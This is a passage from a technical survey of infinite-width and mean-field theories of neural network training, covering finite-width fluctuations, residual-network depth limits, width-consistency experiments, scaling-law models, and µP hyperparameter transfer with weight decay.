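One case needs no sampling. Take a two-layer linear network and one example, scaled so that Φ = G = 1 before training. Then dh/dt = γ₀Δz, dz/dt = γ₀Δh and f is the average of zh divided by γ₀. If H is the average of h², which equals the average of z², these give

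df/dt = 2HΔ and dH/dt = 2γ₀²fΔ, and hence H = √(1 + γ₀²f²)

When the output reaches a target of 1, H has grown from 1 to 1.005 for γ₀ = 0.1, 1.41 for γ₀ = 1 and 10.05 for γ₀ = 10. The tangent kernel is 2H, so stronger feature learning speeds up training.

In general, with P training examples and T time steps, each correlation function is a PT × PT matrix, so memory grows as P²T² and computing time as P³T³. For 10 examples and 100 steps, P³T³ is 10⁹, about the same as the PN²T operations needed to train a network of width N = 1,000. For all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image data set, and 100 steps, a single correlation matrix would have 2.5 × 10¹³ entries. Solving the theory takes less computation than training the network only if N is much larger than PT.

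### Comparison with trained networks

Because this takes so much computation, Bordelon and Pehlevan directly tested the theory on only 10 images from CIFAR-10, using networks with three hidden layers and tanh for φ. The predicted feature kernels, and the predicted distribution of the neurons' inputs before and after training, matched those measured in a network of width 2,500. Cosine similarity between predicted and measured kernels, computed over 10 random initializations, showed near-perfect agreement from a width of about 500.

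A second test measured the effect of the response terms, R and S. Earlier theories often assumed that the backward weights are independent of the forward ones, which amounts to setting R = S = 0. For linear networks with five hidden layers of width 1,000, trained on 100 examples at γ₀ = 1, this assumption gave the wrong loss curve, as did an expansion in small γ₀, while the full equations matched the measured curve. At γ₀ = 1.5, dropping the response terms made the predicted change in the feature kernels too small. The response terms therefore have a visible effect at ordinary widths once features move substantially.

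These experiments show that the equations are accurate for small tasks. Convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels also trained similarly on two CIFAR-10 classes when γ₀ was the same, but this comparison tests only whether width matters. The next section covers such tests at larger scale.

### Fluctuations at finite width

Two wide networks with different random initial weights do not behave identically. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculated the differences from the probability factor exp(N·S). Near its maximum, this factor is approximately Gaussian, with covariance equal to 1/N times the inverse of −S″, where S″ is the matrix of second derivatives of S. Kernels and outputs therefore fluctuate around their DMFT values by an amount on the order of 1/√N.

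A feature kernel fluctuates because it is an average over N neurons, and this sampling alone gives it a variance of order 1/N. An error in one layer's kernel then changes the Gaussian inputs of the next layer, and an error in the output changes every later weight update.

The lazy regime shows how this works in time. Suppose that there is one training example and that the tangent kernel K is constant in time, with mean 1 and variance κ/N over initializations. The error is then exp(−Kt), and to leading order

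standard deviation of the error = t√(κ/N) × exp(−t)

average error = exp(−t) × (1 + κt²/(2N))

With κ = 1 and N = 100, the error at t = 1 varies by 10% of its typical value, and its average is 0.5% above the infinite-width value. At N = 10,000, the variation falls to 1% and the excess to 0.005%. Averaging the predictions of many networks removes the variation but not the excess. Bordelon and Pehlevan confirmed their general formula for the lazy case using 500 two-layer networks of width 100.

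Feature learning reduces the variance of the final kernel and predictions in two-layer networks. In deeper networks with strong feature learning, the kernel variance can build up considerably from layer to layer, although the kernels' signal grows faster than their noise.

In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, outputs varied less in wider networks and in those with stronger feature learning, as predicted. But narrow networks trained on a noticeably different timescale from wide ones even after averaging over many of them, which Bordelon and Pehlevan attribute to a shift in the average tangent kernel. They also found that the first correction in 1/N was not enough for large data sets and realistic tasks. The 1/√N rule describes how differences shrink with width, but it does not guarantee that a network of a given practical width is close to the limit.

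### Residual networks of growing depth

So far L has stayed fixed while N grows. Modern networks are also deep, and they usually have a residual structure, in which each block adds a correction to a vector that runs through the whole network. Such a network has two widths. The embedding dimension D is the length of the running vector h, and the hidden width M is the number of neurons in a block. Leaving out factors of D, block ℓ computes

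h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + (1/(LM)) Σⱼ vⱼφ(uⱼ·h_ℓ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the block's M neurons and L is now the number of blocks. The prefactor 1/(LM) does the job that 1/N does in a two-layer network, with the neurons of all blocks counted together.

Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proved that with D fixed, training such a network for a fixed number of steps approaches a definite limit as L grows, whatever the value of M. The running vector then follows a differential equation in the depth s = ℓ/L,

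dh/ds = average of vφ(u·h) over the neurons at depth s

Chizat calls this the neural mean ODE. For a network of L blocks with M neurons each, the error is of order 1/L + 1/√(LM). The first term comes from replacing a continuous curve with L discrete steps, and the second from sampling LM neurons instead of infinitely many. One neuron per block is therefore enough if there are many blocks. In experiments with 100 gradient steps, the output error followed 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM), which is about 0.024 for L = 100 and M = 1.

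Multiplying the prefactor by a number that grows with the network's size makes each block come to behave like its linear approximation, a form of lazy training. For blocks with two weight matrices, as above, Chizat also tracked the dependence on D and found an error of 1/L + √(D/(LM)).

The step to large D brings back the DMFT. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved that the network and its limit differ by at most order

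1/L + √(D/(LM)) + 1/√D

when L, M and D grow together, provided that D and log L grow no faster than M. In the limit, the coordinates of the running vector are independent copies of one random process, which obeys equations with correlation and response functions. Part of the proof asks how the system changes when one more coordinate joins it, the same device that produced the Marchenko–Pastur law. The bound holds for any order of the limits. By contrast, results such as Yang and Hu's keep the depth fixed, so a large-depth limit can come only afterwards.

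Measured errors in the running vector match this rate, but errors in the output are smaller. Gibson and Reisinger (2026) explained why in *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets*. The output depends on only a few directions of the running vector, and the sampling error along any one direction is about 1/√(LM). The error of the whole vector combines all D directions, so it is √D times larger. For convex losses and fixed D, they proved that the output error is at most of order 1/L + 1/√(LM) + D/(LM). The last term is the square of the vector's sampling error.

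The following shows the size of each term for L = 100 and M = D = 1,000, ignoring constants.

| Source of the error | In the running vector | In the output |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete blocks | 1/L = 0.01 | 1/L = 0.01 |
| Finite number of neurons | √(D/(LM)) = 0.1 | 1/√(LM) + D/(LM) = 0.013 |
| Finite embedding dimension | 1/√D = 0.03 | 1/√D = 0.03 |

A larger D reduces the last error and increases the one above it. The number of parameters, P, is proportional to LMD. For a given P, the best choice of L, M and D gives an error in the running vector that scales as P^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many parameters. The error in the output scales as P^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many. The output error is smallest when M and D grow as L², which is close to the shapes of large models in use.

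### A limit without memory

The response functions make the limit hard to analyse because each step depends on the whole history. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass showed in *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (2026) that these residual networks can be described without them. If the initial u and v are Gaussian, their distribution is the same in every direction, and the running vector stays in the space spanned by the input and output weights. For 10 input numbers and one output, that space has 11 dimensions. Under ordinary gradient descent, the infinitely large network therefore trains exactly like Chizat's mean ODE in 11 dimensions with Gaussian initial neurons.

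The memory remains in the initial weights, which the mean ODE keeps explicitly. After a gradient step, u contains a multiple of v·b, where b is the backward signal, so the average of vφ(u·h) contains a term proportional to b. Integration by parts turns that term into a response function, as it did for W and Wᵀ, and so recovers the DMFT equations.

The paper also removes the condition that D grow no faster than M. The language model GPT-6 Astra found the complete argument from a single prompt. The paper tests the predicted rates on CIFAR-10 with 219 network shapes and ten gradient steps. The error in the running vector fell in proportion to the parameter budget raised to the power −0.133, against a prediction of −0.122 for this data set. The output error fell with an exponent of −0.273, faster than the expected −0.2.

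Yao and colleagues reach a different conclusion for residual networks with one weight matrix per block and a prefactor of 1/√L. They argue that the echo in each block has size 1/L², so the total over L blocks vanishes as L grows and independent backward weights give the right limit. This argument fails for a linear network. Let f = a·JUx/N, where J is the product of L factors I + W_ℓ/√L, and take one small step on U. As in the earlier example, the output moves by ε|Jᵀa|²/N. Each factor multiplies the squared length of a vector by 1 + 1/L on average, so the output moves by ε(1 + 1/L)^L, which is 2.70ε at L = 100 and tends to 2.72ε. With independent backward weights, only the identity parts of the factors contribute, and the output moves by ε at every depth.

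The formula of Yao and colleagues counts only the update in the block directly below. The updates in all the lower layers contribute to the same echo, and together they raise its size in each block to 1/L, so its total across blocks does not vanish. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with width 128, the loss curves for shared and independent backward weights nearly coincided at moderate depth. The echo evidently had little effect on the loss in those runs, but equations that omit it describe the linear case incorrectly.

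### A fixed number of steps

All of these theorems assume a fixed number of training steps as the network grows. The DMFT also assumes a fixed number of examples, and Bordelon and Pehlevan warn that it may fail if the number of examples grows in proportion to N or the training time in proportion to log N. The constants in the March bound of Chaintron and colleagues grow faster than exponentially with both the number of steps and the number of examples. Their November bound does not depend on the number of examples, but its constants can grow exponentially or faster with the number of steps.

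These constants are probably far too pessimistic. Even a constant of e to the power of the number of steps would be 3.3 million after the 15 steps of the March experiments, where the constants that fitted the error in the running vector were 0.8 and 2.5. Zhang and Hayou measured the error in linear residual networks with the prefactor 1/√L. It fell as 1/√N throughout training. After the first few steps, it also fell as 1/L with depth, faster than the 1/√L in their theorem.

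Experiments of 10, 15 or 100 steps provide little evidence about long training, however. Yao and colleagues trained for longer, 30 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, and the distance from their proposed limit still fell roughly as 1/L + 1/N. None of the limits in this section covers the late overfitting that Montanari and Urbani predict.

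## The same network trained at different widths

The theorems in the previous section bound the distance between a finite network and its limit, but their constants are too large to show whether a real network is wide enough. Researchers can test this directly by training the same architecture at several widths under µP and comparing the runs. Beyond some width, making the network wider should no longer change the loss curve, the output on each input or the learned features.

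### Widths at which networks agree

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment on images and text in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. Networks of every width saw the same batches in the same order. Most runs used fresh data at every step, so the networks could not memorize examples. On ImageNet, where images repeated, random distortions made each repeat nearly new. Nobody can train an infinitely wide network of this kind, so they used their widest network as a stand-in. They also checked that networks of neighbouring widths became more alike as width increased.

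| Data | Network | Length of training | Width at which loss curves nearly coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | residual convolutional network | one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet, about a million photographs | residual convolutional network | four passes | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103, about 100 million tokens (word fragments) from Wikipedia | transformer with four layers | one pass | about 4,000 |

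Practical networks reach these widths. The language model GPT-3, from 2020, has a width of 12,288.

Networks of different widths matched in more than their average loss. The score a network gave to the correct answer on a single test image or hidden word followed nearly the same path throughout training from one large width to another. After training on CIFAR-5m, the inputs to the neurons of the last block were no longer Gaussian, but their distribution was almost identical across widths, as dynamical mean-field theory predicts. The feature kernels also converged, as did the attention matrices, which set how strongly a transformer links each pair of words in a passage. With a batch size of 32 and a high learning rate, even the jumps in loss caused by single batches lined up early in training.

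Two finite networks can resemble each other without either being near a limit. Each doubling of the width could in principle change the loss by less than the one before without the loss ever converging, just as the terms of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … shrink while their sum grows forever. To rule this out, Vyas and colleagues fitted the late training loss on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 with the formula C·N^(−β) + D, where N is the width. The fit had an R² above 0.99 and a β well above zero, so the loss appears to approach a definite value D.

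The agreement depends on µP. Vyas and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 under µP and under the lazy 1/√N scaling, set up to behave identically at width 128. Under the lazy scaling, wider networks trained more slowly, performed worse and aligned their tangent kernels less with the target, because they learned features more slowly. Under µP, wider networks trained slightly faster and settled sooner. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) reports a cleaner comparison, in a model simple enough for its update equations to be written out. Over 100 random initializations and widths from 64 to 65,536, networks under µP stayed closer to their own limit than networks under the two common alternatives did to theirs. That comparison covers only 2, 5 and 10 steps, so it gives little evidence about long training.

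Loss curves at different widths also lie closer together when feature learning is stronger, according to *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024), which varied both width and feature-learning strength.

### Where the curves separate

On ImageNet and Wikitext-103 the agreement does not last. Networks of different widths follow the same curve at first, then the narrowest falls behind, then the next narrowest. Vyas and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained versions of the language model GPT-2 on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. The width needed to approximate the infinite network therefore grows with the length of training, so the widths in the table apply only to the training runs listed beside them. The figure of 4,000 is for a small transformer trained on 100 million tokens. A model trained on thousands of times as much text would need to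 be wider, but this experiment does not determine how much wider.

The fitted exponents β are a second problem. The fluctuation calculation in the previous section gives a gap that shrinks as 1/N on every task, but the measured exponents varied from task to task and differed clearly from 1. Late in training, then, a practical network is not just the infinite-width network plus a small correction.

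If random initialization only added noise to the infinite network's predictions, one could remove it by averaging the outputs of many networks with different initial weights. Such a collection is an ensemble. Vyas and colleagues split the excess loss of a finite network into two parts:

- the variance, which is the gap between a single network and a large ensemble of the same width;
- the bias of narrow width, which is the gap between that ensemble and the infinitely wide network.

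At large widths, the bias and variance were both small. At narrow widths, ensembling helped, but the bias was much larger than the variance, and a single wide network performed better than an ensemble of narrower ones. The bias was larger on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 than on CIFAR-5m.

To find its origin, Vyas and colleagues trained three-layer networks in the lazy regime on a quadratic polynomial in five dimensions. They could predict the loss of an ensemble from the tangent kernel averaged over initializations. The eigenvalues of this average kernel hardly changed with width, but in narrower networks more of the target lay along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, which gradient descent learns slowly. The final kernels of the networks trained on CIFAR-5m differed between widths in the same way.

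Networks of different widths disagree in another way when they reuse training data. When Vyas and colleagues trained for many passes over a 200,000-image subset of CIFAR-5m, the training loss kept changing with width even for the widest networks, although the test loss still converged as width increased. When they trained on 50,000 images, half of them with wrong labels, all the networks overfitted, and some ensembles of narrower networks did better than ensembles of wider ones.

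The same reversal occurs in language models. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, trained transformers on Wikitext. When the models read 100 million tokens once each, wider models always did better. When they read 5 million tokens repeatedly, wider models could overfit and end up worse. The advantage of width in the earlier experiments therefore depended on fresh text.

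### Slow directions in a random spectrum

A linear model reproduces the main pattern, in which widths agree early and separate late, and it can be solved with the Marchenko–Pastur law. In *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, Bordelon and Pehlevan consider linear regression with M coefficients and P examples. The inputs are isotropic, meaning that their entries are independent with mean zero and variance one, and the targets contain no noise. Let h be the vector of errors in the coefficients. Under gradient descent with small steps,

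dh/dt = −(ΨᵀΨ/P) h

where Ψ is the P × M matrix of inputs. The part of h along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), so its square shrinks as e^(−2λt). A random target starts with an equal share of error in every direction. With an initial test loss of 1,

L(t) = average of e^(−2λt) over the Marchenko–Pastur spectrum with q = M/P

The slowest direction has the eigenvalue at the lower edge, (1 − √q)², and its squared error decays with a relaxation time of 1/(2(1 − √q)²). For q = 0.25 (four examples per coefficient), the edge is at 0.25 and the relaxation time is 2. For q = 0.81 (1.23 examples per coefficient), the edge is at 0.01 and the relaxation time is 50. With unlimited data, every eigenvalue is 1 and the relaxation time is 0.5.

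Here the random matrix comes from the data. In a random-feature model it comes from the network. This model is a two-layer network in which the first layer keeps its random initial weights and gradient descent trains only the output weights. It serves as a stand-in for a lazy network of finite width. Suppose that the target is a linear combination of M underlying features ψ(x), and that the network of width N sees only N random mixtures of them:

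f(x) = w·Aψ(x)/√N

The matrix A is fixed, with independent entries of variance one. If data are unlimited and the features isotropic, the error in the coefficients of ψ obeys

dh/dt = −(AᵀA/N) h

This is the regression equation with the width in place of the number of examples, so the same spectrum applies with q = M/N. For M = 1,000 features, the slowest relaxation time depends on the width as follows.

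| Width N | q = M/N | Smallest eigenvalue | Slowest relaxation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 1,235 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 500 | 2 | 0 | never finishes |

At early times these differences hardly show. The eigenvalues have mean 1 and mean square 1 + q, so for small t

L(t) ≈ 1 − 2t + 2(1 + q)t²

The loss of the infinitely wide network has the same expression with q = 0. The gap is therefore 2Mt²/N, which halves when the width doubles, for any target. At t = 0.1 the loss is 0.823 for the network with N = 4,000 and 0.819 for the infinite one. At t = 5 the two losses are about 0.005 and 0.00005, because only the slow directions still contribute to them.

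Narrow width also biases the model. Averaging the coefficient errors of many networks replaces L(t) with the square of the average of e^(−λt). For small t this exceeds the infinite-width loss by Mt²/N, so even an infinitely large ensemble removes only half of the early gap. When N is smaller than M, each network learns nothing in M − N directions, which leaves a loss of 1 − N/M. Averaging reduces this loss to (1 − N/M)², as in Bordelon and Pehlevan's formulas for regression with too few examples, which involve the same matrix.

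With M = 1,000 and N = 500, a single network ends at a loss of 0.5, the average of two networks at 0.375 and an infinite ensemble at 0.25. With N = 100, a single network ends at 0.9 and an infinite ensemble at 0.81. A single network of width 1,000 eventually reaches 0, which no ensemble of narrower networks can match. One wide network also beat an ensemble of narrower ones in the experiments of Vyas and colleagues.

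However, the bias in this model has a different source from the bias in their lazy networks. The average of AᵀA/N over initializations is the identity, so the average kernel is the same at every width, and the bias comes entirely from the kernel's fluctuations around that average. In the three-layer networks, the average kernel changed with width. A real network may well have both kinds of bias, but the random-feature model includes only one.

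When both width and data are limited, the spectrum alone no longer determines the loss. The error then obeys

dh/dt = −(AᵀA/N)(ΨᵀΨ/P) h

The loss can rise during training even though the product of the two matrices has only real, nonnegative eigenvalues. The product is not symmetric, so its eigenvectors are not orthogonal. Large components along different eigenvectors can cancel at the start and then decay at different speeds, which leaves a larger error than before. Bordelon warns in the tutorial that when N = P, the test loss of this model grows as √t, even without noise in the targets. Predicting the loss curve requires the correlation function of dynamical mean-field theory as well as the eigenvalues.

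A related problem arises in networks that learn features. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) notes that when the width is comparable to the number of training examples, the feature kernels behave as random matrices, with spectra quite different from those at infinite width. Increasing the width can remove this effect if the set of examples is fixed, but the effect remains if the number of examples grows along with the width.

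### Limits set by time, width and data

Isotropic features make every part of the target equally hard to learn. In real data, a few features carry much of the variation and many weak ones carry the rest. The dynamical model of Bordelon and colleagues adds this uneven structure to the random-feature model. With features ordered from strongest to weakest, they assume that the k-th eigenvalue of the infinite-width tangent kernel falls as k^(−b) and the target's variance in feature k falls as k^(−a). The target's total variance beyond the first k features then falls as k^(−(a−1)).

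Training time, width and the number of examples each limit how many features the network can learn.

- **Time.** Feature k takes a time of about 1/λ, or k^b, to learn. By time t the network has learned about the first t^(1/b) features, and a loss of about t^(−(a−1)/b) remains.
- **Width.** The N random mixtures span only N directions, so even unlimited training on unlimited data leaves a loss of about N^(−(a−1)).
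- **Data.** P examples likewise determine only about P features, which leaves P^(−(a−1)).

The width and data exponents cannot exceed 2b, but this cap matters only for unusually easy tasks. Bordelon and colleagues confirmed the three laws in simulations with a = 1.5 and b = 1.25. At these values, the loss falls as t^(−0.4), the floor set by width falls as N^(−0.5), and the floor set by data falls as P^(−0.5). A tenfold increase in width therefore lowers the width floor by a factor of 3.2.

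The cutoff at N features is gradual. After long training with unlimited data, the average error of many networks along feature k is still a fraction of about

1/(1 + (N/k)^b)

of its initial value. With N = 1,000 and b = 1.25, this is 5% for the 100th feature, 50% for the 1,000th and 95% for the 10,000th. Since the formula already averages over initial weights, no ensemble can remove these errors. At a fixed amount of computation, one larger network is therefore better than several small ones whenever a larger N lowers both the bias and the variance.

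In the model, a network's loss follows the infinite-width curve until a time of about N^b, when the number of features learned, t^(1/b), approaches the width N. With b = 1.25, a tenfold increase in width makes the agreement last 18 times as long. Before that time, the gap shrinks with width as 1/N for every task. Afterwards it shrinks as N^(−(a−1)), which depends on the task. Both patterns match what Vyas and colleagues saw.

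A fixed amount of computation C is proportional to N·t. The best use of it lets the time and width limits bind together, so t ≈ N^b. This gives

N ∝ C^(1/(1+b)), t ∝ C^(b/(1+b)), loss ∝ C^(−(a−1)/(1+b))

In the simulated example, N grows as C^0.44 and t as C^0.56, so training time should grow somewhat faster than model size. Bordelon and colleagues note that measurements on language models show a small asymmetry in this direction. When b is close to 1, model size and training time should grow at about the same rate.

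They also tested the exponents on residual networks that sort the images of CIFAR-5m into living and non-living subjects. From the tangent kernel at initialization they measured b ≈ 2.0 and a − 1 ≈ 0.15, which predicts that the loss falls as C^(−0.05). Linearized versions of the networks followed this law closely. At that rate, halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much computation.

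Networks of the same kind did substantially better than this when they learned features. The spectrum of a trained network's kernel was flatter, with b ≈ 1.4 instead of 2.0, and the leading eigenvector explained more of the task as training went on. But the loss fell faster than even the exponents from this final kernel predicted. The random-feature model therefore gives the right exponents for lazy networks on real images but the wrong ones for the networks people use, because its kernel cannot change during training.

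### A kernel that grows during training

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, also let the matrix A change during training, at a speed set by γ. If γ = 0, A stays fixed, as in the model above. If γ > 0, the network can reweight its N initial features but cannot build features outside their span. Without that restriction, even a network with N = 1 could fit the target exactly.

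Write β = (a − 1)/b for the exponent with which the loss falls in time when the kernel is fixed. If β is below 1, the target has infinite norm in the function space of the initial kernel. The weights then have to keep growing as training fits more of the target, and the kernel grows with them. Suppose that the loss falls as t^(−χ). The theory shows that the kernel then grows as t^(1−χ), so a time t of training does as much as t^(2−χ) would with a fixed kernel. The loss must therefore fall as t^(−β(2−χ)), and the two exponents agree only if

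χ = β(2 − χ), which gives χ = 2β/(1 + β)

For very hard tasks, where β is near zero, feature learning nearly doubles the exponent. If β is above 1, the kernel stabilizes, the exponent stays at β, and feature learning changes only the constant factor.

For the CIFAR-5m networks above, β = 0.15/2.0 = 0.075 and χ = 0.14. The best loss for a given amount of computation would then fall as C^(−0.072) instead of C^(−0.05), and halving the loss would take about 15,000 times as much computation instead of a million times.

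The floor set by the width stays the same, because the network still has only its N initial features. A network that learns faster reaches this floor sooner, so by this estimate networks of different widths should separate earlier when they learn features. In the experiments that varied feature-learning strength, however, stronger feature learning made networks of different widths behave more alike. Those runs may have ended before the floor mattered, but the model does not explain the closer agreement.

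Its predictions for training time are more accurate. Bordelon and colleagues trained four-layer networks of width 512 to fit functions on a circle, where they could choose β by changing the target or the activation. The measured exponents matched the formula both above and below β = 1, and also on a million synthetic handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5m, strongly feature-learning networks followed the predicted curve at first and then improved faster than predicted. Bordelon and colleagues suggest that models whose features can leave the span of the initial features might account for the difference.

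## Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

A training run for a large language model costs too much to repeat with ten different learning rates, so engineers would like to find the best learning rate on a small model and reuse it on the large one. This works only if the best value is the same at both sizes or changes with size in a known way. The networks of different widths in the previous section follow nearly the same loss curve under µP for much of their training, which suggests that they may also share a best learning rate.

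### Deriving µP for one hidden layer

Take a linear network with one hidden layer and a single number as input:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + v_Nu_N) · x

Let the input weights uᵢ start with size one and the output weights vᵢ with size s, and give them separate learning rates η_u and η_v. One gradient step adds η_uθvᵢ to uᵢ and η_vθuᵢ to vᵢ, where θ is a number of order one that depends on the input and the error. The new output, divided by x, is

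Σ uᵢvᵢ + η_vθ Σ uᵢ² + η_uθ Σ vᵢ² + η_uη_vθ² Σ uᵢvᵢ

The sum of the uᵢ² is about N, and the sum of the vᵢ² is about s²N. µP follows from three demands:

- each feature uᵢx changes by order one, so η_u·s ≈ 1;
- the update of the output weights changes the output by order one, so η_v·N ≈ 1;
- the update of the input weights changes the output by order one, so η_u·s²·N ≈ 1.

Dividing the third condition by the first gives s = 1/N, and then η_u = N and η_v = 1/N. This is the mean-field scaling again, with the factor 1/N moved from the output into the weights and learning rates.

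Standard initialization uses s = 1/√N. If both learning rates are 1, the first step changes the output by about Nθ, which is 10,000θ at N = 10,000. Dividing both learning rates by N removes the factor of N, but each feature then moves by only N^(−3/2), or one part in a million at this width.

Most language models train with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so each weight moves by about η per step, however small its gradient. The same requirements now give η_u = 1, η_v = 1/N and s = 1/N. A deep network also has hidden matrices, where each neuron computes a weighted sum of N inputs. If the changes in its N weights all push this sum in the same direction, the sum changes by N·η, so η must be proportional to 1/N.

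AdamW is Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) gives the following scalings for transformers. The standard version uses one learning rate for all layers, which falls as 1/N because the hidden matrices require that scaling.

| Part of the model | Initial variance | Learning rate | Weight decay coefficient |
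|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (turns each token into a vector) | 1 | 1 (standard: 1/N) | 1 (standard: N) |
| Hidden matrices | 1/N | 1/N | N |
| Output layer | 1/N² (standard: 1/N) | 1/N | N |
| Normalization layers | – | 1 (standard: 1/N) | – |

µP also changes attention, which scores how well two vectors of length d match. The standard model divides the score by √d, which is right for independent random vectors. During training the two vectors become correlated, so their inner product grows like d, and µP divides by d.

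### Tuning small and training large

Yang, Hu and colleagues turned µP into a tuning method in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They first trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. With standard scaling, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as width grew from 256 to 8,192. Under µP, the best learning rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192.

They then tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model of width 4,096 by searching for settings on a 40-million-parameter version of width 256. The search used 7% as much computation as training the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. But the rerun used a different form of attention and lower numerical precision, so µP may not account for the whole difference. The comparison for the language model BERT-large was not affected by such changes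 in attention or precision. Settings tuned on a 13-million-parameter model gave BERT-large a test loss of 1.683, against 1.731 for a well-tuned published baseline. When the team copied settings from the small model without µP, training diverged.

Developers soon adopted the method. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the LLM360 project and the open models Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A used variants of µP. Meta's Llama 4 used an internal technique called MetaP, and the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used µP. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites *Tensor Programs V*.

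### Updates that stop lining up with their inputs

The 1/N learning rate for hidden matrices depends on the claim that a neuron's weight changes line up with its inputs. Kosson and colleagues tested this claim on LLaMA language models of up to about a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens.

Let a layer compute Y = WX, where X has one column for each token in the batch, and let ‖·‖ be the square root of the sum of squared entries. They define

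weight alignment = ‖WX‖ / (‖W‖‖X‖)

update alignment = ‖ΔW·X‖ / (‖ΔW‖‖X‖)

where ΔW is the change in W at one step. Dividing one by the other gives

‖ΔW·X‖/‖WX‖ = (update alignment / weight alignment) × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖

The left side is the relative change in the layer's output, which should not depend on width. Random weights have an alignment of about 1/√N. With one example per batch, an SGD update is a multiple of that example's input, so its alignment is 1. The ratio of the update's alignment to the weights' alignment is then about √N, so the relative weight update must shrink as 1/√N. The weights start with size 1/√N, so the relative update under Adam is about η√N at the start of training, and η must fall as 1/N, as µP also prescribes.

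In the LLaMA runs, the ratio started at a value that depended on width but soon fell to about 1 at both width 128 and width 2,048. By the formula, it should have stayed at 11 for width 128 and 45 for width 2,048. µP therefore shrinks the wide network's relative updates by a factor of four to correct for a difference that exists only briefly.

The explanation that Kosson and colleagues propose is interference between tokens. For one neuron, each token in the batch adds a multiple of its own input vector to the weight update. When a token passes through the layer again, its output changes through its own contribution and through those of the other B − 1 tokens. Independent random vectors of length N overlap only by about 1/√N, so each of the other contributions is weaker by that factor. They have random signs, so their sum grows as √B. Relative to the token's own contribution, the total interference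 is therefore

√B × 1/√N = √(B/N)

The LLaMA batches held 1,048,576 tokens. At N = 2,048, the interference is about 23 (√512) times the token's own contribution. In some layers, which have 6,144 inputs, it is about 13 times that contribution.

Real tokens also share some signal, which Kosson and colleagues include in a simple noise model. If φ is the ratio of the squared length of the average gradient to the variance of the individual gradients around it, then

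update alignment ≈ √(1/N + 1/B + φ/(1 + φ))

For φ = 0.1 this gives 0.31 at width 128 and 0.30 at width 2,048, so the alignment hardly depends on width, as µP requires. For φ = 0 it gives 0.088 and 0.022, which are exactly the alignments of random weights, so the ratio is 1 at both widths. φ is large early in training, when the gradients of different tokens agree, and falls later as they disagree more. The weights also gradually become a sum of recent updates and so acquire a similar alignment.

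The infinite-width theory does not capture this effect because it takes N to infinity at a fixed batch size, so B/N goes to zero. In the LLaMA runs, B/N was 512. The noise model describes plain gradient descent on a single neuron, so its numbers are only a guide to Adam, but the measured ratio does not depend on that model.

### How weight decay sets the size of the updates

The usual version of AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ is now the weight decay coefficient, and then adds an update of size about η. If the update is perpendicular to the current weights, the mean squared weight ρ² follows

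new ρ² = (1 − ηλ)²ρ² + η²

Decay removes about 2ηλρ² per step, and the updates add η². These balance when ρ² = η/(2λ), and each update is then a fraction

η/ρ = √(2ηλ)

of the weights. Only the product ηλ matters. A later section takes up the corresponding balance for SGD.

µP divides the learning rate by the factor m by which the width has grown. If λ stays the same, the relative update at balance shrinks by √m. If λ is multiplied by m, the product ηλ stays fixed and so does the relative update. People call this second choice independent weight decay, because the amount of decay per step does not depend on how µP scales the learning rate. The following shows the result for a learning rate of 0.004 and a weight decay of 0.1 at width 128, values from one of the LLaMA experiments, assuming a constant learning rate.

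| Network | η | λ | First update, relative to the weights | Update at balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 128 | 0.004 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| Width 2,048, learning rate not scaled | 0.004 | 0.1 | 18% | 2.8% |
| Width 2,048, µP, λ unchanged | 0.00025 | 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Width 2,048, µP, independent weight decay | 0.00025 | 1.6 | 1.1% | 2.8% |

At the start, the alignment ratio is four times larger in the wide network, so its updates need to be four times smaller, and µP makes them so. Once the ratio has fallen to 1 at both widths, the relative updates should be equal, and among the µP rows only independent weight decay makes them equal. In the LLaMA runs, the best learning rate transferred well with independent weight decay and poorly with λ unchanged.

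Without weight decay the result lay in between. The weights keep growing, with ρ² ≈ tη² after t steps, so the relative update tends to 1/√t. Its size therefore stops depending on width, but it also cannot be adjusted through the learning rate.

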